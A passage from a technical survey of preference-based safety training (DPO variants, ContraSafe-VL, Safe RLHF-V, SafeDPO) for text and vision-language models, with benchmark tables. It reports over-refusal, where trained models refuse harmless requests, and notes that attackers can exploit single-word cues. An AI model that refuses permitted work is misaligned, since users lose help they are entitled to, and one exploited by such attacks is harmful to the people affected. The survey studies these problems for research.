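Wang and colleagues tested the anchor on Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. On MMHalBench, which scores answers about images from 0 to 6 and penalizes hallucinations, standard DPO scored 2.28 without the anchor and 2.36 with it. The full method, which also includes a loss comparing two images, scored 2.50 without the anchor and 2.96 with it. The anchor therefore added only 0.08 to standard DPO but 0.46 alongside the image comparison. Adding opposite anchors on the rejected response, meant to keep its reward below zero, barely changed the score (2.98). These results measure accuracy rather than safety. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based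 Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reuses the anchor for models that take audio input, again with $\delta = 0$.

### Redesigning the loss

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trace the problem to a form that most of these losses share:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\big(\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

DPO and IPO differ only in the function $\ell$, so the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can both fall under either method. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, IPO reduced the log-probabilities of the chosen responses even more than DPO did.

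Suan, the method, splits the loss into two parts. The first compares the policy's own probabilities, without the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) + \tau\big)$$

The constant $\tau$, set to 1, makes the push fade sooner on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. The second part penalizes each response separately for moving away from the reference policy, in either direction:

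$$\mathcal{L}_R = \sum_{y \in \{y^+,\, y^-\}} \log \cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\log\cosh$ is zero at zero and grows almost linearly far from it. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_P + \beta \mathcal{L}_R$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second term adds 0.86 if the chosen response rises by 5 and the rejected one falls by 15, and 1.86 if they fall by 10 and 30 respectively. Unlike in DPO, $\beta$ directly controls drift on the stored responses.

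Cherednichenko and Klypa first trained eight text-only base models with SFT on general instructions, then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF, a text safety dataset. In the run they plotted, which used Gemma-2, the chosen responses became much less likely under DPO but not under Suan. The table averages their results over the eight models.

| Training | Attack success, HarmBench | Refusals of harmless requests, OR-Bench | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval (1–5) |
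|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

DPO was the safest of the four methods against harmful requests, so Suan's advantage is its balance between safety and usefulness. The comparison somewhat favors Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings on some of the benchmarks it was tested on and ran the other methods with default hyperparameters.

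DPO seems to have reduced the probability of the chosen responses in both this study and Razin and colleagues', but here the models refused far too much instead of too little. This is probably because Cherednichenko and Klypa built their preference pairs from safe and unsafe responses. Training therefore made harmful answers less likely, and the lost probability apparently went to refusals of all kinds.

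Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) base Balanced DPO on a different diagnosis. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, they argue that a model overfits when it "comprehends" one response in a pair better than the other. They measure comprehension by mutual information, calculated as the average drop in the model's uncertainty about the next token when it is given the prompt. They split 20,000 text pairs in half by the size of the gap in this measure between the two responses. Training on the large-gap half produced higher reward margins but less safe models. Mistral-7B trained on the small-gap half scored 1.28 points higher on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points higher on the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

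Their loss multiplies the two log-ratios by separate weights:

$$\lambda^+ = \frac{2\,(I^-)^{a}}{(I^+)^{a} + (I^-)^{a}}, \qquad \lambda^- = \frac{2\,(I^+)^{a}}{(I^+)^{a} + (I^-)^{a}}$$

$I^+$ and $I^-$ are the mutual information of the chosen and rejected responses, and $a$ is 1.5. The response with more mutual information gets the smaller weight. Another factor keeps the overall size of the gradient the same as in DPO. On Qwen2-7B, the share of safe responses to StrongReject rose from 80.5% before training to 84.0% with DPO and 92.0% with Balanced DPO.

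The method works well on these tests, but it doesn't fix likelihood displacement and could make it worse. Zhao and colleagues report that on unsafe prompts, the chosen response tends to have more mutual information than the rejected one. If it has twice as much, the weights are 0.52 for the chosen response and 1.48 for the rejected one. Training then does less to raise the probability of the chosen response and more to lower that of the rejected one. In the worked pair, the loss before the scaling factor is 0.02 when both responses become less likely and 0.08 when the chosen response becomes more likely. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure the chosen responses' probability, and they leave images to future work.

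### Measurements on vision-language models

There is less direct evidence from models that read images, and it is mixed. Wang and colleagues write that the chosen response often becomes less likely during DPO with images, but they give no figure. *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that the log-probability of the chosen responses stayed fairly stable while that of the rejected ones fell steadily.

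The most detailed measurements come from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*. They trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 pairs covering image description, question answering and reading text in images. With DPO at beta 0.1, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose at first, then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to about −25.

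Huang and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, but it doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition. An implicit reward of +2 at beta 0.1 means the log-probability of the chosen responses is still 20 above its starting value, so it has lost only part of an earlier gain. That is much milder than the fall of 48 in Llama's refusal training. The pairs also weren't about safety, so the experiment can't show whether a vision-language model would lose refusals in the same way.

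One proposed explanation is that when DPO makes the rejected response less likely, it also makes the words that the two responses share less likely, such as the correct name of an object. This can be only partly right. If both responses begin with the same words, those words contribute equally to both halves of the gradient and cancel out, so the gradient comes only from the point where the responses first differ onward.

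Their method, ACPO, reduces the push on the rejected response once the margin is large enough:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r^+ - \hat{\alpha}\, r^-\big), \qquad \hat{\alpha} = \frac{r^+ - 0.1\,(|y^+| + |y^-|)}{r^-}$$

Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the implicit rewards, and $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. ACPO limits $\hat{\alpha}$ to between 0.3 and 0.95 and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. For two responses with 100 tokens in total, the target margin is 10. When the margin is below that, ACPO is nearly the same as DPO. If the chosen reward is 4 and the rejected reward is −8, the margin is 12 and $\hat{\alpha}$ is 0.75, so the push on the rejected response is a quarter weaker relative to the pull on the chosen one.

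With ACPO, the chosen reward settled near +10 and the final margin was slightly larger than DPO's. On POPE, the object hallucination test, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.48 before training, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO. But preventing the chosen reward from falling may not be enough to protect accuracy. IPO barely changed the rewards, yet it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's POPE score from 88.80 to 85.57, a larger drop than with DPO.

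## Making the preference depend on the image

Anchors, SFT terms and redesigned losses change how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each response, but both responses in a pair still answer the same question about the same image. The pair therefore contains no information about how the answer should change if the image did. If the wording alone reveals which response is better, the policy can learn the preference without using the image.

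### Two ways to widen the margin

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split the policy's preference for the chosen response into a text part and an image part:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid I,x)}{\pi(y^- \mid I,x)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)}}_{\text{text part}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid I,x)}{\pi(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid I,x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)}}_{\text{image part}}$$

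The text part is the policy's preference when it gets only the question, and the image part is what the image adds. DPO's reward margin is beta times the growth in the sum of the two parts relative to the reference policy. In the earlier worked pair, the sum grew by 20, which gave a loss of 0.127. The loss would be the same if all the growth were in the text part, but the policy would then also prefer the warning more strongly when the photograph shows carrots.

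The split cannot detect the shortcut of warning whenever any image is present. A policy that does this would have a large image part, because the formula compares the image with no image. Detecting this shortcut requires a second image with different content.

Wang and colleagues, who developed MDPO, demonstrated the problem in 2024. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Bunny with DPO on 10,000 general preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The version trained without images scored about the same on MMHalBench, or slightly higher. However, DPO with images had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement that the images could have contributed to.

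Reward models give clearer evidence. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three general preference datasets, with and without images, and tested how often the models picked the chosen response in held-out pairs.

| Training and testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

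The text alone was almost enough to predict which response was preferred. DPO trains a policy rather than a separate reward model, but it fits an implicit reward to the same kind of label, so it can learn the same shortcut. The shortcuts also worked poorly on other data. Reward models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own dataset and 68.1% on the other two. Response length was only a small part of the cue, since accuracy without images fell just slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses.

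Their remedy is to give more weight to training pairs that a text-only reward model gets wrong, which raised accuracy on other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. The same weighting could be tried in DPO, but it would also give more weight to mislabelled pairs, because a text-only model's predictions disagree with many of the incorrect labels.

Feng and colleagues compared LLaVA's internal vectors for 200 samples, some with the original image and some with the key content removed, and found that the two groups largely overlapped both before and after DPO. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because photographs differ so much from one another that the groups could overlap even if removing the key content shifted every image's vector consistently.

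### Safety prompts that give the answer away

The shortcut of ignoring the image is easiest when the question is harmful by itself. Ji and colleagues criticized SPA-VL for including such questions. Adding the image raised Qwen2-VL-7B's rate of unsafe responses by only 7 percentage points on SPA-VL, compared with 24 on BeaverTails-V.

However, these increases measure how one model behaves, not how much the image changes the right answer. A model may respond unsafely to an image just because its safety training covers images poorly. Wu and colleagues measured the prompts more directly by having a model rate their safety from 1 to 5, where 4 and 5 count as safe.

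| Prompts | Text only | Text and image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 2.79 | 2.95 | +0.16 |
| BeaverTails-V | 1.96 | 2.17 | +0.21 |
| ContraSafe-VL pairs, safe image | 3.84 | 4.26 | +0.42 |
| ContraSafe-VL pairs, unsafe image | 3.84 | 2.51 | −1.33 |

By this measure, BeaverTails-V is no better than SPA-VL. Its prompts already look unsafe without the image, and the image makes them look slightly safer on average. But the average change can be small even when individual images cause large changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If Wu and colleagues had pooled the safe and unsafe images in their own pairs, the average change would have been only −0.46.

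Hu and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-7B after DPO on 30,000 SPA-VL pairs with the same model after DPO on text-only pairs. On VLSafe, an older benchmark in which the text reveals nearly all the harm, the safety rate was 99.9% with SPA-VL and 98.0% with text-only pairs. On VLSBench, where only the image reveals the danger, the rates were 27.0% and 14.0%, up from 6.6% before training. Training with images helped, but most of what the model learned from SPA-VL didn't carry over to dangers it had to find in the image. The two benchmarks used different judges, and LLaVA is weak at interpreting images, so reliance on the text probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the benchmarks.

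Sometimes the cue is a single word. *Safety Mirage* (2025) describes how safety fine-tuning data can link words like "what" to answering instead of refusing. A model trained on such data may answer a harmful question because it begins with one of those words, and an attacker can exploit this by changing one word.

The same habit causes needless refusals. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization*, took ten unsafe requests that LLaVA had handled correctly and swapped each image for a harmless one. One request asked how to get "these items" from the Mexican border into the United States, first with a picture of drugs and then with one of a suitcase. The pass rate fell by 50%, because the model kept treating harmless requests as dangerous. Ten requests is a very small sample. This LLaVA had no safety training with images, so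 DPO didn't cause the habit, but ordinary preference pairs that show each question with only one image do little to correct it.

### A loss that compares two images

MDPO adds a second loss that keeps the question and the response fixed and changes the image. With $I$ for the image that fits the response $y$ and $I'$ for one that fits it less well, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid I',x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I',x)}\right)$$

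Suppose $y$ is the warning about grapes, $I$ shows grapes and $I'$ shows carrots. If training raises the warning's log-probability by 10 for both images, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at 0.693, its starting value. If it rises by 10 with the grapes and falls by 10 with the carrots, the loss drops to 0.127 with a beta of 0.1. So the policy can't reduce this loss by learning from the text alone.

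However, training can reduce the loss just by making the warning less likely with the carrot image, without making it more likely with the grape image. This is one reason MDPO also includes its anchor on the chosen response.

With both additions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MMHalBench rose from DPO's 2.14 to 2.39, a smaller gain than Bunny's. Bunny improved most on questions with a false premise about the image, from 1.50 to 4.17, where one would expect attention to the image to help. But the additions also made descriptions less complete. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, Bunny mentioned 67.4% of the objects in the images, compared with 74.1% after DPO.

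The image loss looks like DPO, but it doesn't follow from the same derivation. As Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, the term $\beta \log Z(I,x)$ cancels in DPO only because both responses share an image. With two images, the reward gap is

$$r(I,x,y) - r(I',x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid I',x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I',x)} + \beta \log \frac{Z(I,x)}{Z(I',x)}$$

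and MDPO drops the last term. The earlier example with two possible responses shows how large that term can be. With the grapes, the warning had a reward of 1, beta was 0.5 and $\beta \log Z$ was 0.41. Suppose that with the carrots the "go ahead" has the reward of 1 instead, and that the reference policy still warns 20% of the time. Then $\beta \log Z$ is 0.91. The warning's true reward gap between the two images is 1, but the gap in implicit rewards is 1.49, and the dropped term accounts for the difference of 0.49.

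It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Making a warning more likely with an image of grapes than with one of carrots is a sensible aim, whether or not it follows from RLHF. But the image loss gives no guarantee about how large that difference in likelihood should become.

Liu and colleagues restore the cancellation by giving each image its own chosen response and using it as the rejected response for the other image. With $y$ the right answer for $I$ and $y'$ the right answer for $I'$, their main loss is

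$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y) - r(I,x,y')\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(I',x,y') - r(I',x,y)\big)$$

Each half is ordinary DPO on a single image, so $Z$ cancels. The symmetry also removes the text shortcut. A policy with no preference has a total loss of 1.39. If it learns to favor the warning by a margin of 2 whatever the image shows, the first half falls to 0.13, but the second rises to 2.13, so the total increases. Liu and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the two margins similar in size. They tested the method on hallucination benchmarks but not on safety.

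### Choosing the second image

MDPO's rejected image is a random crop covering less than 20% of the original. Wang and colleagues compared this crop with other choices of rejected image on Bunny. The last column shows how many responses mentioned objects that weren't in the image.

| Rejected image | MMHalBench score | Responses with invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| Crop, 0–20% | 2.96 | 27.0% |
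| Crop, 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7% |
| Standard image distortions | 2.82 | 32.3% |
| Unrelated image | 2.81 | 40.7% |

An unrelated image is too easy to reject, while a distorted one may still show everything the response mentions. The small crop keeps part of the original scene but usually removes the evidence for the response.

Crops have a serious limitation for safety. A crop of the grapes photograph might show only the dog's ear, which supports neither the warning nor "go ahead", so the policy learns only to give the warning less readily when the food isn't visible. An image of carrots, by contrast, makes "go ahead" the correct answer. The policy could also reduce the loss by learning to tell whole photographs from close-ups, without learning anything about danger.

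Feng and colleagues choose what to remove more carefully. They make several copies of an image, cover a random area of the same size in each, and keep the copy that CLIP rates least similar to the original. This should remove the content that most affects CLIP's similarity score, which may not be the content that matters most for safety. Covering the dog might change the CLIP vector more than covering the grapes, even if the grapes matter more for safety.

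Blind Preference Optimization, Li and colleagues' method, uses only the original image. The model also answers each question without the image, and this blind answer becomes an additional rejected response. LLaVA's safety rate was 61% before training, 82% after DPO and 89% after the blind method. That is a useful gain for little extra work, but the safety rate alone can't show whether the model has stopped refusing to help with the suitcase. Because the method contrasts an image with no image, it also doesn't directly teach the model to tell a harmless picture from a dangerous one.

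### How ContraSafe-VL builds its pairs

Wu and colleagues built ContraSafe-VL to teach that distinction. Of its 53,101 examples, 20,230 form 10,115 contrastive image pairs. The two examples in a pair have an identically worded question, but one image makes it safe and the other makes it unsafe. The remaining 32,871 examples are single image-question combinations, added for variety.

The images come from SPA-VL, BeaverTails-V and two general collections. People first wrote example questions. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, then repeatedly received five images and ten of these examples, chose suitable images and wrote new questions. It discarded questions that were already risky as text and kept those that became unsafe only with their image. The filter missed some questions that the judge considered unsafe on their wording alone, because the questions in the pairs averaged below 4 (3.84)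 without an image in the ratings above.

To make the second image, Qwen3-VL writes an instruction for an edit, such as replacing the grapes with carrots, and an image-editing model carries it out. Qwen3-VL then checks that the new image follows the instruction, has no obvious flaws and still fits the question.

The team edits some unsafe images to make them safe and some safe images to make them unsafe. Edited images often have slight flaws in texture or lighting. If every edited image were the safe version, the policy could learn to answer freely when it detected these flaws and refuse when it didn't. Editing in both directions makes the flaws much less predictive of the label.

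In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) edited images only from unsafe to safe. They found the results more realistic, because an unsafe image usually has one thing wrong with it, and removing that is a small change. They made the pairs mainly to test models that classify images, where a telltale flaw does less damage than in training a policy, but they also trained small safety classifiers on them.

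Their edits often went wrong. An automatic check rejected 72% of them, and people rejected 23% of those that passed. ContraSafe-VL uses a newer editing model and adds a step in which three models (Qwen3.5-397B, Gemma-4-31B and SingGuard-8B) judge each image with its question. The final label still comes from models, by majority vote, and the team keeps a pair only if one half is labelled safe and the other unsafe.

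Model judges aren't very reliable on near-identical images. Helbling and colleagues gave several models a written safety policy and asked whether each image violated it. None exceeded 76% accuracy, and GPT-4o reached 63%. Those models are older than ContraSafe-VL's judges, and they judged the images without an accompanying question. Their most common mistake was to call both images in a pair safe. In ContraSafe-VL, this mistake would remove the pair instead of mislabelling it, so the labels may be more accurate than these results suggest. But the subtlest pairs are the most likely to be removed, which leaves mainly differences that current models can already recognize.

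### Training on the pairs

Each example in ContraSafe-VL also has a chosen and a rejected response, selected from nine models' answers. Wu and colleagues add DPO on these responses to MDPO's image loss, with equal weight, along with a small SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

In the image loss, $I$ is always the image the response $y$ was written for, whether that image is safe or unsafe. When $y$ is the warning, training makes it less likely for the carrot image, which counters over-refusal. When $y$ is "Yes, carrots are a healthy snack", training makes it less likely for the grape image, which counters harmful compliance. A cropped image can't counter harmful compliance in the same way, because it doesn't show a danger.

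Wu and colleagues compared five preference datasets on three models. Every run started from an SFT model trained on ContraSafe-VL's chosen responses and used the same optimization settings. The table gives the average share of harmless responses across eight benchmarks.

| Preference data | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, SFT only | 87.14 | 88.98 | 90.52 |
| RLHF-V | 87.18 | 89.36 | 90.23 |
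| MM-RLHF | 95.46 | 93.94 | 93.03 |
| SPA-VL | 93.77 | 94.58 | 95.27 |
| BeaverTails-V | 93.71 | 96.14 | 94.77 |
| ContraSafe-VL | 96.89 | 96.93 | 96.35 |

ContraSafe-VL has the highest average on all three models. Its gains of 6 to 10 points over RLHF-V mean little, because that dataset targets hallucinations. ContraSafe-VL beats the best alternative for each model by 1.43, 0.79 and 1.08 points. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the closest competitor is MM-RLHF, which covers general tasks as well as safety and adds no contrastive image pairs to the training.

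On VLSBench, where the text is harmless, ContraSafe-VL leads the best alternative by 4.15, 3.80 and 2.72 points on the three models, and it has the highest score in all six categories of harm. On JailBreakV, where the text usually reveals the harm, it loses on two of the three models. It scores 79.64 with Qwen3-VL-8B, against 84.29 for SPA-VL, and 86.07 with InternVL3.5-8B, against 87.14 for BeaverTails-V. One would expect these results if the image pairs specifically improve the use of images. The results also suggest that the image pairs don't replace training on harmful text.

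Training on ContraSafe-VL largely preserved general ability. On three tests of image understanding and mathematics, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 66.27 before this training and 65.72 after it, compared with 62.27 to 63.75 after training on the other datasets. The advantage comes mostly from mathematics. InternVL3.5-8B improved slightly, from 56.82 to 57.64, and Qwen2-VL-7B lost about a point.

### Over-refusal and the amount of data

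Wu and colleagues measured over-refusal on MOSSBench and on the harmless part of VLSU, a benchmark of combined image and text risks. Preference training for safety can make all three models refuse more than before. Wu and colleagues report that training on ContraSafe-VL led to higher safety and less over-refusal than training on the other datasets.

They also trained on subsets of different sizes. The safety score for the full set matches Qwen2-VL-7B's.

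| Examples | Safety score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.90 | 4.06% |
| 5,000 | 91.35 | 5.01% |
| 10,000 | 93.21 | 7.02% |
| 20,000 | 95.85 | 8.86% |
| 30,000 | 96.73 | 8.46% |
| 50,000 | 96.40 | 7.21% |
| 53,101 | 96.89 | 6.26% |

As the number of examples grows to 20,000, the model becomes safer but also refuses more harmless requests. Beyond that, safety rises by only about a point, and the model refuses fewer harmless requests. A plausible explanation is that the model quickly learns to refuse anything suspicious and needs more examples to learn when an image makes a request harmless.

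The size of the fall in over-refusal is uncertain, though. Going from 50,000 to 53,101 examples reduced it by almost a point, which is a lot for 6% more data, so differences of about a point may be chance. The trend is probably real, since over-refusal fell steadily over three steps. But the image pairs may not be the cause, because 46% of all the examples are safe requests and a larger subset contains more of those too.

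### How much credit the image pairs deserve

Only the ContraSafe-VL run used the image loss, and ContraSafe-VL's responses come from newer models than SPA-VL's. The comparison of datasets therefore can't separate the effect of the image pairs from the effect of better responses.

Wu and colleagues addressed this with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, on Qwen2-VL-7B. One version dropped the image pairs and the image loss, leaving plain DPO. Two others kept the loss but replaced the rejected image with a random 20% or 50% crop of the matching image. The full method balanced safety and over-refusal better than all three, especially at high levels of safety. The crop versions are the most informative because they change only the rejected image. Their weaker results support the view that the second image should change the right answer, not merely hide the evidence for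 it.

The version without image pairs removes both the pairs and the image loss, so it doesn't separate their effects. Plain DPO on both halves of each pair might already teach much of the distinction, because the same question would appear with a warning as the chosen response for one image and a helpful answer for the other. A text-only preference for warnings would fit one half and fail on the other. Training with the pairs but without the image loss would show whether the loss is needed. The symmetric loss of Liu and colleagues would be another natural test, since both halves already have their own chosen responses.

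The shared starting point may also favor ContraSafe-VL. All the runs began with a model that had learned to imitate responses from that dataset, and DPO tends to work better when the chosen responses are ones the model might produce anyway. Running a second comparison that starts from the original models, or from models given SFT on neutral data, would remove this advantage.

The choice of judges raises a bigger doubt, because SingGuard-8B and Gemma-4-31B graded the trained models and had also voted on which image in each pair was unsafe. This gives the dataset an advantage over the others.

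SingGuard is also lenient on VLSBench, the benchmark that matters most here. It rated 80.05% of the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B's responses harmless, whereas Hu and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the judge, reported a safety rate of 13.77% for the same model. The main reason is probably that GPT-4o counted a response as safe only if it refused or warned about the danger, while SingGuard assessed whether the response itself was harmful. A bland answer that overlooks the grapes can therefore be rated harmless by SingGuard but unsafe by GPT-4o. After training on ContraSafe-VL, the model scored 96.52% with SingGuard, but that score doesn't measure how often the model noticed the danger and told the user.

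## Balancing safety against helpfulness

Safety training is meant to keep a model useful as well as harmless. A model that refuses every question about feeding a dog can't help anyone poison one, but it is useless to an owner who wants to know what is safe to feed their pet. An ordinary preference pair has only one label to cover both goals.

### One label for two judgements

Suppose a judge scores each response for safety, $s$, and for helpfulness, $u$, and prefers the one with the higher weighted total. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses is

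$$w_s\,(s^+ - s^-) + w_h\,(u^+ - u^-)$$

and the label records only that this sum is positive. When a refusal beats detailed instructions for a crime, safety decided the label. When a full answer beats a refusal, it was probably helpfulness. DPO computes the same loss in both cases, so the policy has to work out from the prompt which kind of response to favor. That is hard when only the image separates a harmless request from a harmful one.

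### Training on one goal at a time

BeaverTails-V has separate labels for the safer and the more helpful response, so Ji and colleagues could train on each goal alone. They ran DPO and PPO on each set of labels and compared the results with Safe RLHF-V, their constrained method that uses both. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with those of its base model. The table gives the win rates on BeaverTails-V, where 0.5 means no better or worse than the base model.

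| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B, helpful | LLaVA-1.5-7B, safe | Qwen2-VL-7B, helpful | Qwen2-VL-7B, safe | LLaVA-1.6-7B, helpful | LLaVA-1.6-7B, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 0.851 | 0.235 | 0.796 | 0.630 | 0.737 | 0.494 |
| DPO, safety labels | 0.441 | 0.793 | 0.599 | 0.831 | 0.379 | 0.758 |
| PPO, helpfulness labels | 0.672 | 0.528 | 0.651 | 0.506 | 0.610 | 0.451 |
| PPO, safety labels | 0.253 | 0.957 | 0.357 | 0.883 | 0.443 | 0.594 |
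| Safe RLHF-V | 0.770 | 0.579 | 0.720 | 0.689 | 0.630 | 0.580 |

The conflict between safety and helpfulness is clearest for LLaVA-1.5. DPO on helpfulness labels made it much less safe, and PPO on safety labels made it very safe but much less helpful. Qwen2-VL shows less conflict, since DPO on either set of labels improved both. This may be because Qwen2-VL was safer to begin with. Before training, it gave about half as many unsafe responses to the dataset's prompts as LLaVA-1.5, so there were fewer cases where making its answers more helpful meant helping with something harmful.

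Safe RLHF-V doesn't have the highest safety score for any of the three models here, but it balances safety and helpfulness better than the other methods. Ji and colleagues also tested on MM-SafetyBench and SPA-VL, and theirs was the only method that beat all three base models on both helpfulness and safety in every test. However, its advantage over plain DPO is small for Qwen2-VL. Averaged over the three tests, DPO on safety labels scored 0.58 for helpfulness and 0.75 for safety, while Safe RLHF-V scored 0.64 and 0.72.

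Win rates measure only relative improvement. The paper's headline safety gain of 34.2% matches an average win rate of 0.671, which is 34.2% above 0.5. It doesn't mean that harmful responses fell by 34.2%.

### A constraint with an adjustable penalty

Safe RLHF-V trains a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the safety labels, with positive costs for harmful responses. It then uses PPO to maximize the average reward $J_R$ while keeping the average cost $J_C$ at or below zero:

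$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\mu \ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta) + \mu\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The multiplier $\mu$ determines how heavily training penalizes harm. While the average cost is above zero, $\mu$ grows and the updates concentrate on safety. Once the cost falls below zero, $\mu$ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more. In the training run that Ji and colleagues plotted, $\mu$ soon hit the upper bound they had set for stability, then fluctuated and finally fell to zero. When they kept $\mu$ fixed, Qwen2-VL's results depended heavily on the value chosen, and in extreme cases the model produced gibberish. When $\mu$ could adjust, both win rates stayed near 0.7 regardless of its starting value.

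The formal constraint applies to every response, but in practice the multiplier is adjusted using a moving average of the costs. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero, so safe responses can offset a very harmful one. The method also requires separate models and text generation during training, both of which DPO avoids.

### Combining the scores before labelling

A simpler option is to combine the two scores first and run ordinary DPO on the resulting labels. *BSO* (2026) describes two such methods for text models. C-DPO subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and relabels each pair by the result. CAN calculates the best multiplier in advance and builds new pairs from the combined score. The weighted sum in ContraSafe-VL works similarly.

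Changing the weight on harmlessness can reverse a label. In the earlier ContraSafe-VL example, a slightly riskier answer about grapes scores higher than a refusal at a weight of 0.8. At 0.9, the other value that Wu and colleagues used, the refusal scores higher, 0.67 to 0.60.

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) study this problem in reinforcement learning in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*. They note that a smaller weight on the secondary goal makes such reversals rarer but can't rule them out, because a large enough difference in the secondary score can still outweigh the primary one. Their method shrinks the secondary score whenever it conflicts with the primary one, so that it can weaken the primary preference but never reverse it. Developers could use a similar rule to label DPO pairs. A refusal judged slightly safer would then remain the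 preferred response whatever the weight on helpfulness, which is good only if that small difference in safety is real.

### Reordering the pairs in SafeDPO

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the stricter goal that the model should never give an unsafe response. It replaces the reward of every unsafe response with minus infinity. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the formula for the best policy then becomes zero for those responses, so they get no probability, and the safe ones keep their usual order.

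With such a reward, any safe response beats any unsafe one. Developers can therefore get the right labels from pairs ordered by helpfulness plus a safe-or-unsafe verdict on each response:

- If the chosen response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
- If the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, drop the pair.

Applying these rules to SPA-VL would swap or drop each of the almost 11,000 pairs whose chosen response MD-Judge rated unsafe. BeaverTails-V already has the helpfulness labels and safety grades that the method requires. However, Kim and colleagues tested the method only on text models.

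SafeDPO also adds a constant $\gamma$ to the loss for pairs of a safe and an unsafe response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m - \gamma)$$

Here $m$ is the reward margin after any swap. In the earlier worked pair, the margin is 2 and the gradient weight has dropped to 0.12. With $\gamma = 5$ the weight would still be 0.95, so training would keep pushing the two responses apart for much longer. In theory $\gamma$ doesn't change the best policy, because the ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe response is already infinite. In practice, safety stayed high for every value of $\gamma$ from 0 to 20, but $\gamma = 50$ reduced helpfulness.

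Kim and colleagues compared several methods on XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. SACPO trains for helpfulness first and then for safety. Safe RLHF is the text-only predecessor of Safe RLHF-V.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered safely |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe chosen response | 0.4% | 26.5% |
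| DPO, harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Dropping the pairs with an unsafe chosen response (second row) barely helped, whereas SafeDPO, which swaps the chosen and rejected responses in many of them, produced no unsafe responses. In these pairs, the more helpful response is the harmful one, so safety and helpfulness conflict. Filtering them out removes the examples that teach the model to put safety first.

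SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 10 for DPO trained on harmlessness labels. Cherednichenko and Klypa also found that SafeDPO, like DPO, was among the safest methods but refused more harmless requests and gave poorer answers. Errors in the safety verdicts could make over-refusal worse. If a classifier wrongly flags a useful answer as unsafe, SafeDPO swaps a correctly ordered pair and trains the model to prefer the refusal.

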